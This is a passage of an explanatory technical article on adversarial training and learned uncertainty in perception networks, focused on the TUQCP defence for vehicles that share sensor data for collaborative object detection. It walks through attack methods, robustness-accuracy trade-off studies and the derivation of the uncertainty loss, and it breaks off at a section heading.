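# Combining Adversarial Training with Learned Uncertainty in Perception Networks: Accuracy under Attack and Clean Performance

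## What are adversarial training and learned uncertainty, and why combine them?

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a photograph or a laser scanner's point cloud, into a description of the scene, such as a class label or a set of boxes around cars. A network that does this well on ordinary inputs can still fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly, often with high confidence. Adversarial training exposes the network to such attacks during training so that it learns to give the right output despite the alterations. Learned uncertainty addresses the misplaced confidence by adding an extra output, or a source of randomness, that indicates how far off each answer may be.

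Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Collaborative Object Detection Under Adversarial Attacks*, combine adversarial training with learned uncertainty in TUQCP, a defence for vehicles that pool their sensor data. Other groups have built related designs, mostly for image classification. Researchers expect the uncertainty to do two rather different things, and what the combination adds to either part alone depends on which of these they expect.

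### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network handles correctly, yet produces a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such inputs exist because deep networks behave much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so many small changes can add up to a large one. If there are 10,000 values with an average weight of 0.05 in size, and an attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction makes the output worse, the total changes by 5. On one photograph, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned.

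The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Most work measures it in the maximum norm, where no value may change by more than ε. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the scale of the values. On images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.007 is invisible, while a change of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read a handwritten digit altered that much.

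A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights. That knowledge is enough to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, in other words the direction in which to push each value so that the error grows. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

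Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the true answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and projects the result back into the budget after each one. In the maximum norm, this means clipping every value that differs from the original by more than the budget allows.

In an invented example, a classifier has two inputs and the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$. It outputs class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. The true class is A, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.07. The attacker wants to lower the score, so they should decrease $x_1$ and increase $x_2$.

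| Stage | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
| After step 1 (inside the budget) | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.05 | A |
| After step 2, before projection | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.30 | B |
| After step 2, projected back | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | B |

After the second step, both values have moved by 0.14, which exceeds the budget, so the projection pulls them back to the limit of 0.10. The attack still succeeds. In a linear model, a single step of 0.10 would have reached the same point. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, so an attack that recomputes it after every small step usually does more damage than one that uses only the first gradient.

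### Training against the attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $S$, that makes the loss on a training example as large as possible. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss rather than the loss on the original example. In practice the developer alternates between the two, attacking a batch of examples with the current weights, taking one training step on the attacked batch, and then attacking the next batch with the new weights.

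Searching for the worst-case disturbance matters more than simply training on disturbed inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error stayed between 86% and 90%, because random noise mostly cancels out and rarely points in the harmful direction. The 17.9% figure is generous because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

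Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any gradient-based attack. Against the strongest attacks they ran, their trained networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Gaining this kind of accuracy under attack usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, meaning accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

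PGD can also overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradients were zero almost everywhere, so PGD failed, a problem usually called gradient masking. Dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of its decisions, and the measured robustness fell. As a minimum test for new defences, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. They ran the standard ensemble and a version that takes slightly more computation on more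 than 50 published models, and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in all cases but one. AutoAttack is designed for classifiers and its losses compare class scores, so it does not apply directly to a network that outputs boxes.

### How a network learns to be uncertain

The literature commonly divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, and more study can't resolve it. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a handwritten "5" that could equally be an "S". Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning can reduce it. Their example is a person who has to judge whether a mushroom is poisonous from its looks.

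The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case of non-aleatoric uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source can remove, but a single observation of a different kind can. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two ideas. Attacked inputs also do not fit neatly into either category, because an attacker's perturbation is not sensor noise and more ordinary driving data would contain no examples of it. The distinction remains useful mainly because different designs capture different kinds of uncertainty.

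The cheapest design is a variance output. Alongside its prediction $\hat y$ the network outputs $\hat\sigma^2$, an estimate of how widely the prediction's error spreads. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained both outputs with one loss:

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat\sigma^2$$

The network can learn $\hat\sigma$ without uncertainty labels because the loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma$ equals the size of the actual error. If a prediction is off by 2, the loss is 2.00 at $\hat\sigma = 1$, 1.19 at $\hat\sigma = 2$, and 1.51 at $\hat\sigma = 4$. As a side effect, the network learns less from examples for which it predicts a large error, which Kendall and Gal call loss attenuation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is proportional to $1/\hat\sigma^2$, so for the same error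 it is a quarter as large at $\hat\sigma = 2$ as at $\hat\sigma = 1$.

A variance output captures aleatoric uncertainty. To capture epistemic uncertainty, a Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a distribution of possible values. A common approximation switches off random parts of the network and runs the same input several times. If three runs put a car at 10, 12 and 14 metres, the variance of those distances (about 2.7) estimates the epistemic part, and the average of the three variance outputs estimates the aleatoric part. This method needs several runs per input, which Huang and colleagues consider impractical for real-time tasks.

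An evidential model avoids the repeated runs. This classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and these amounts determine a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If the choice is between "5" and "S", the model's best guess is one half for each both when it has plenty of equal evidence for the two and when it has none, but the distribution is narrow in the first case and wide in the second. A last family of designs adds random noise to the network's weights or internal signals and learns the strength of that noise during training.

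### Detection shared between vehicles

A single vehicle cannot see round a parked lorry, and its sensors lose detail with distance. In collaborative detection, vehicles send each other what they have sensed, and the receiving vehicle (the ego vehicle) combines it with its own data. They can share at three stages, which *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes as raw sensor evidence, learned representations and object-level decisions. Early fusion combines raw point clouds, intermediate fusion combines feature maps (the arrays of numbers that each vehicle's network computes from its scan), and late fusion combines the bounding boxes of detected objects.

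The fusion stage determines what a dishonest participant can alter. With late fusion, the attacker adds or moves a box. With early fusion, the attacker has to forge a point cloud. With intermediate fusion, the attacker has to forge a feature map whose distortion survives merging and detection, which *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) rates the hardest of the three attacks. TUQCP covers early and intermediate fusion, with white-box attackers who perturb the data they send. A perturbation budget on a feature map has no visual meaning, so it does not provide the usual assurance that a person would not notice the change. TUQCP also assumes that the ego vehicle is honest, and *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing defences in general for this assumption.

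Detectors need a different score from classifiers. Whether a predicted box is correct depends on its overlap with the true box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 4 metres long and equally wide, and one is shifted forward by 1 metre, they share 3 metres of length and together cover 5, so the overlap is 0.6. The predicted box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and as wrong at 0.7. Each predicted box also has a confidence score. When an evaluator lowers the minimum confidence for a box to count, the detector finds more of the real objects but usually produces more false boxes. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, on a scale from 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues report AP at both overlap thresholds.

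### Two hopes, two tests

Adversarial training leaves many errors in place, and the network can be highly confident in them. When Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Researchers therefore hope that a learned uncertainty will flag attacked inputs, or at least the wrong outputs they cause, so that a driving system can slow down or ignore a suspect bounding box. Huang and colleagues write that ideally higher uncertainty should go with a higher probability of misdetection.

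They also expect the uncertainty loss, which feeds back into the detector during training, to make the boxes themselves more accurate under attack.

A network's accuracy under attack can improve without its uncertainty becoming a better warning of errors, and vice versa. Suppose one network gets 40 of 100 attacked inputs right and has high uncertainty on exactly the 60 it gets wrong. Its uncertainty identifies every error, but its accuracy is still 40%. Suppose another network gets 70 right but has the same uncertainty on all 100. It is more accurate, but its uncertainty doesn't help identify the errors.

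Kendall and Gal found that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data, which makes a variance output less reliable for detecting attacks. Adversarial training might fix this by adding attacked inputs to the training data, so that the variance output can learn from them. This is probably the best argument for combining the two methods, though it only covers attacks that resemble the ones in training. Kendall and Gal also reported accuracy gains of 1–3% over non-Bayesian baselines on labelling pixels and estimating depth, which they credited to loss attenuation, but they used ordinary images with ordinary noise. Under adversarial training, the examples with the largest errors tend to be the attacked ones, so attenuation could reduce how much the network learns from them.

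Testing the flag requires checking whether uncertainty separates right outputs from wrong ones on attacked inputs. One way is to let the network decline its most uncertain cases and measure accuracy on the rest. The test must also let the attacker target the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues describe attacks that deliberately raise or lower it, some without changing the predicted label. Attackers may not even need to target the uncertainty. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) treated label accuracy and the detection of attacked inputs as separate tasks, and found that Bayesian networks failed at detection even when the attacks targeted only the label.

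Testing the claim about accuracy requires comparing the AP of two detectors that have the same architecture and adversarial training, face the same attack at test time, and differ only in the uncertainty loss. If the combined system were compared with an undefended detector, adversarial training alone could account for the whole gain. The attack must also be strong, because an additional loss can change the scale of a network's outputs and therefore its gradients. A higher AP under PGD might then mean only that PGD had become less effective.

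One of Huang and colleagues' aims is to reduce average uncertainty. A reduction may accompany better boxes, but AP measures box quality directly. A reduction also doesn't show whether uncertainty can warn of errors, which depends on how much it differs between right and wrong outputs, regardless of the average.

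## What does adversarial training alone cost in clean accuracy?

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the same network architecture. Standard training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under attack, while adversarial training with PGD gave 87.3% and 45.8%. Adversarial training alone therefore lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under attack by 45 points. Whether an uncertainty component could recover any of the lost clean accuracy depends on why adversarial training reduces it.

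### An example in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial classification problem in which adversarial training reduces clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. The input also has $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the class.

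With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features, each has a mean of $2/\sqrt{d} = 0.02$ and a standard deviation of 1, so a single one is nearly useless. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.02 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01. The average is then two standard deviations away from zero and has the correct sign 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04, the strong feature drops from 1 to 0.96 at worst and keeps its sign. The mean of the weak features moves from 0.02 to −0.02, so their average now has the wrong sign 97.7% of the time.

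| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

When Tsipras and colleagues made the weak features a little more informative, with a mean of at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, clean accuracy was above 99% and accuracy under attack was below 1%. Standard training relies on the weak features because they raise clean accuracy, but adversarial training has to give them up.

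A classifier that used both types of feature would face the same problem. Consider an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Without an attacker, this mostly happens when the true class is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of that class. With an attacker, it happens when the true class is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is the case for 95% of that class. The classifier can't tell these cases apart, so it must give the same output in both. If it outputs −1, it gains a little clean accuracy and loses 19 times as much under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of $\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most $19\delta$, which is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%.

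An uncertainty output could not raise this limit, but it could help detect attacks here. A classifier that reported high uncertainty whenever the strong feature disagreed with the weak average would flag about 7% of clean inputs and 93% of attacked ones.

### Choosing how much clean accuracy to give up

Developers can decide how much clean accuracy to trade away. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. The first is the ordinary error on clean inputs. The second, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

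$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean input $x$ with its true label $y$. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on $x$ and on the attacked version $x'$, whether or not the output on $x$ was correct. The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the strength of this penalty. TRADES reduces to standard training when the weight is zero. When the weight is very large, the easiest solution is a network that gives the same output for every input. No attack can change that output, but the network is useless as a classifier. Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective has no such weight because it contains only the loss on attacked inputs.

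Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels in an 8-bit image.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
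| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. In the same experiment on handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% between the lowest and highest weights, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

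A curve like this is a better baseline than a single adversarially trained network. Suppose adding an uncertainty output to the network trained with a TRADES weight of 1 raises its accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 48% and lowers its clean accuracy from 87% to 85%. Raising the TRADES weight to 2 achieves the same thing without an uncertainty output, so this result wouldn't show that the output helps. To show a benefit, the combined design has to beat the curve on one accuracy when the other is equal.

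Changing the loss can also improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On a WideResNet, a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model. The difference is small, but neither method has an uncertainty output, so it is easy to wrongly credit a gain of about this size to a component that a new design adds.

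### Is the cost necessary?

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack with an example in which two classes alternate in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget, so an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe of the other class. The perfect classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, while one that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both.

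Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images resemble this. In four datasets, they measured the maximum-norm distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart. With the usual budget of 0.031, an attacker could make two images identical by perturbing both only if they were within 0.062 of each other. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

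They then proved that when classes are this far apart, there is a classifier with perfect accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. It measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. A clean CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. A perturbation of 0.031 can change each distance by at most 0.031, so the image stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from the others. The theorem doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example because its two classes follow normal distributions, which extend without limit and therefore overlap.

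The proof is weaker evidence than it may seem. The maximum norm measures only the largest difference in any single pixel value, and almost any two unrelated photographs differ a lot in at least one pixel. The classifier in the proof also can be built only by someone who already knows where each class lies, including images nobody has collected yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution. But the measurements do rule out, at least for these datasets, the simple explanation that the classes are too close together.

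Trained networks may fall short partly because they generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust networks, including those trained with PGD and TRADES, performed much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed this gap and raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Dropout randomly switches off units in the network, and the common Bayesian approximation also uses it. A Bayesian design that uses dropout might therefore gain accuracy simply because dropout helps the network generalise, with no contribution from its uncertainty estimates.

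Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to limited data. They argue that correct extra information can make a model worse. Suppose a linear model has two weights whose true values are 1 and 0, and the training data so far contain no information about either. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, which are 0 and 0. Now add a correctly labelled example in which both features equal 1. Its label is 1, so the weights must sum to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is off by 0.5. If the features have variances of 1 and 10 on new inputs, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Attacked training examples can have a similar effect, since they force the model to fit local detail and leave too little data to determine everything else. The problem disappears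 when there is enough data to determine both weights.

Their remedy, robust self-training, needs only unlabelled images. The developer first trains a standard network on the labelled images, uses it to label a large unlabelled set, and then runs adversarial training on both sets together. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
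|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both adversarial methods improved on both scores. PGD training still lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy compared with the standard network trained on the same extra images, which is the fair comparison. So the extra data removed much of the loss, but not all of it.

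The two groups' results on dataset size seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it only as the dataset grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks with more labelled data. Both could be right if the drop first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues that describes this pattern for small perturbations, though only in simulations.

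Network size also affects accuracy. At a TRADES weight of 1, and under the same budget and number of attack steps, Zhang and colleagues' WideResNet beat their ResNet-18 by 1.6 points on clean images and 4.5 points under attack. Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy, depending on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against small rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

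Overall, the evidence suggests that limited data and imperfect training cause much of the drop in accuracy on ordinary images. An uncertainty component could therefore recover some clean accuracy without contradicting any theorem. But extra data, a larger network and dropout can also do this, so an experiment testing the uncertainty component has to hold them fixed.

These experiments are also several years old and mostly use PGD, so they are more useful for explaining the trade-off than for estimating its current size. For classifiers, a stricter reference is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack and accepts results from adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack seems to overestimate a model's robustness. It covered more than 120 models in 2021. A developer can use it to check whether a classifier with an uncertainty output, such as an evidential model,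 is competitive with classifiers that lack one. Because the models differ in many ways at once, the comparison can't isolate what the uncertainty contributed.

### Object detectors lose more

Detectors are harder to train adversarially because each image contains several objects, and each object adds one loss for its class and another for its box position. An attack on the total loss may concentrate on whichever object is easiest to damage and leave the rest detectable. Training on such attacks protects the objects unevenly.

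Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, addressed this by changing the loss that the training attack maximises. They cap each object's loss terms so that none can dominate, average the losses within each class, and then average across the classes in the image. In a street scene with nine cars and one pedestrian, this raises the pedestrian's weight from the tenth it would have under ordinary averaging to a half. They also tested an object-wise version with the caps but without the class averaging.

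They trained SSD, a detector that predicts classes and boxes in a single pass, on two sets of photographs: PASCAL VOC, with 20 object classes, and COCO, with 80. The attack budget was 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255, nearly the same as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The table gives AP averaged over classes. The scores under attack are for their class-wise attack, the most damaging one they ran. The multi-task method is their own version of an earlier technique that attacks either the class or the box position, whichever does more harm.

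| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 0.6 | 45.1 | 0.3 |
| Multi-task | 46.6 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 7.7 |
| Object-wise | 51.8 | 20.3 | 21.1 | 7.4 |
| Class-wise | 51.3 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 9.2 |

Class-wise training lowered clean AP by 23.9 points on VOC and 21.4 on COCO. That is about a third of the original score on VOC and nearly half on COCO, whereas PGD training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by about a twelfth. Detectors also gain less protection than classifiers. An adversarially trained COCO detector scored 9.2 under attack, compared with 45.1 for the standard detector on clean images. Part of the difference from classification may come from the metric, since AP also depends on where the detector places each box.

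Small changes to the training loss had large effects on AP. In a simpler version of the method, with one cap on the class loss and one on the box loss, setting both caps to 2 gave a clean AP of 53.5 on VOC and 13.2 under the class-wise attack. Caps of 6 gave 43.0 and 19.7, and caps of 8 gave 34.3 and 18.9, which is worse on both measures than caps of 6. Changing the caps, which have no connection to uncertainty, therefore moved clean AP by 19 points. In detectors with a variance output, loss attenuation also limits the influence of large errors. Such a detector might gain or lose AP for much the same reason as one with a different cap, even if its uncertainty estimates were worthless.

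The VOC and COCO figures are not reliable estimates of the loss of clean accuracy in other detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that published results on attacks against detectors are hard to compare because researchers choose different detectors, use full or partial datasets, define their own metrics and place different limits on the attacker. The survey calls for standard evaluation protocols and cites evidence that one-stage detectors such as SSD are easier to attack than detectors that first propose regions and then classify them.

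### Shared perception and consensus

Tu and colleagues (2021) showed that when vehicles share feature maps, a barely noticeable perturbation of one map can cause many false detections. They used adversarial training as a defence. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with ROBOSAC, a defence designed to exclude the attacker.

ROBOSAC assumes that honest messages will not radically change what the ego vehicle detects by itself. The vehicle first runs its detector on its own data. It then picks a few other vehicles at random, runs the detector with their messages included, and compares the two sets of boxes. If they broadly agree, it accepts the joint result. Otherwise it draws another group, and if it runs out of attempts it falls back on its own detections. With a share $\eta$ of attackers, the number of draws $N$ that finds $s$ honest vehicles with probability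 $p$ is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\eta)^s\big)} \right\rceil$$

If a fifth of the vehicles are attackers and the ego vehicle picks three partners at random, the probability that all three are honest is about $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and seven draws are enough to be 99% certain of getting at least one all-honest group.

Li and colleagues tested both defences on simulated laser scans of one intersection, from the viewpoint of one of six vehicles. An attacker could change each value in the feature map by up to 0.5. They trained the detector against PGD and also tested it against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a different optimisation method not used in training.

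| Defence | Attack | AP at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, with five honest partners | None | 81.8 |
| Ego vehicle alone | None possible | 64.1 |
| None | PGD | 44.2 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | PGD | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Carlini–Wagner | 43.2 |
| ROBOSAC | PGD | 77.9 |
| ROBOSAC | Carlini–Wagner | 74.5 |

Adversarial training worked well against PGD, the attack used in training. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the detector performed worse than it would have without information from its partners. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training fails to generalise to unseen attackers, which is hard to reconcile with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that robustness to PGD extends to other gradient-based attacks. Some of the drop may be because the Carlini–Wagner attack ran for 30 steps and PGD for only 15. The test also used only one scene, so it gives little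 idea of how much these figures would vary elsewhere.

The comparison leaves out the clean AP of the adversarially trained detector. Li and colleagues say that adversarial training may cause a small loss of accuracy, but they cite Raghunathan and colleagues' work on classifiers. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the loss for a detector could be much larger. Consensus also lowers accuracy, even if it never makes a mistake, because the vehicle uses fewer messages. In a related experiment, AP was 81.3 with all five honest partners and 78.0 with three.

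Consensus rejects messages that change the detections a lot, and adversarial training could limit the harm from subtler perturbations that pass the check. *Robust Collaborative Perception* (Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues, 2025) combines the two defences for vehicles that share feature maps and tests the result on V2XSet, a collaborative driving dataset, with four white-box attacks and two fusion methods. The combination beat either defence alone at every attack strength tested. The paper also reports better performance on clean data, and an improvement in AP of at least 5%.

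A gain on clean data would be unusual for adversarial training, though Tsipras and colleagues did see gains with small training sets. If the combined system's gain on clean messages is over an adversarially trained detector, consensus may only have recovered some of the accuracy that training lost. If the gain is over an undefended detector, adversarial training on feature maps may behave quite differently from adversarial training on photographs. Telling these apart requires the clean AP of the same detector with no defence, with each defence alone and with both. Poibrenski and colleagues tested adversarial training alone under attack, a control missing from the TUQCP experiments.

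## How is an uncertainty head trained on attacked inputs?

Huang and colleagues built TUQCP on top of existing detectors for shared perception. They added an uncertainty head to each detector and trained the whole system on attacked messages. The head is an output branch that predicts how far off each box coordinate is likely to be. A single loss trains the box predictions and the head together, so the uncertainty estimates can influence where the detector places its boxes.

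### One training step

The training data come from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset in which vehicles at an intersection share laser scans. It has 80 scenes for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing, each with 100 frames over 20 seconds. By default Huang and colleagues assume six agents, two of them attackers. A training step on one frame goes as follows:

1. Pick two agents at random as the attackers. The ego vehicle is never one of them.
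2. Perturb the feature maps that the attackers share (or their raw scans, with early fusion), using 25 steps of PGD on the detector's classification loss. Each step moves every value by 0.1, and no value may end up more than 0.5 from where it started.
3. Run the detector on all the messages, honest and attacked, to get class probabilities and box coordinates.
4. Run the uncertainty head, which has the same structure as the branch that outputs the coordinates, to get a spread $\hat\sigma$ for each coordinate.
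5. Compute the total loss and update the weights of the detector and the head together.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the detector's two original losses and the new one:

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{reg}} + w_2 L_{\text{cls}} + w_3 L_{\text{UQ}}$$

$L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises errors in the box coordinates, $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong classes, and $L_{\text{UQ}}$ is the uncertainty loss. Huang and colleagues don't report the three weights, so it is hard to tell how strongly the uncertainty loss affects the boxes.

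The attack has plenty of steps for its budget, since a value that PGD always pushes in the same direction reaches the limit after five steps, leaving 20 for refinement. The printed algorithm subtracts the gradient of the classification loss at each step, which would make the detector's task easier. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the attack as maximising that loss, and the attack cut one undefended detector's AP by more than half.

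The attack targets only the classification loss, so errors in box position are a side effect. The head is never trained on attacks that target the uncertainty.

The uncertainty loss also covers only real objects. A false box has no true coordinates to compare it with, so it adds nothing to the loss, and training does not push the head to predict a large spread for it. This gap is significant because an attack on classification can create false boxes as well as hide real cars. A driving system can use the spread to judge how precisely the detector has located a car, assuming there is one, but it has to rely on the class probability to judge whether the car exists.

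### Where the uncertainty loss comes from

The loss compares two distributions for each coordinate. The true coordinate $y$ is known exactly, so its distribution is a point mass, with all its probability at $y$. The prediction is a Gaussian centred on $\hat y$ with standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly the Gaussian describes the truth:

$$D = -H - \log \mathcal{N}(y;\hat y,\hat\sigma^2) = \frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \log\hat\sigma + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - H$$

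Here $H$ is the entropy of the point mass, which is minus infinity, so the divergence is infinite whatever the network predicts. But the last two terms don't depend on the network's weights, so we can drop them during training. The first two terms are the uncertainty loss, which is the same as Kendall and Gal's loss because $\frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2 = \log\hat\sigma$.

Write $e$ for the error $y - \hat y$. To find the best spread for a fixed error, set the derivative with respect to $\hat\sigma$ to zero:

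$$-\frac{e^2}{\hat\sigma^3} + \frac{1}{\hat\sigma} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\sigma = |e|$$

The gradient with respect to the prediction has size $|e|/\hat\sigma^2$. It measures how hard training pushes the box towards its true position. For a coordinate that is off by 1.0 metre, the loss and this gradient are:

| Predicted spread $\hat\sigma$ | Uncertainty loss | Gradient on the prediction |
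|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.89 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 0.04 |

A head trained only on small errors might predict a spread of 0.2 metres. If an attack then moves the box by a metre, the loss is 10.89 and the gradient correcting the box is large. Once the head has learned to predict a spread of 1 metre for such errors, that gradient is 25 times smaller, although the box is still a metre off. Widening the spread lowers the loss by 10.39 without moving the box. This is most of the available improvement, since reducing both the error and the spread to 0.2 metres would lower the loss by only another 1.61, to −1.11.

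### Better warnings can mean weaker correction

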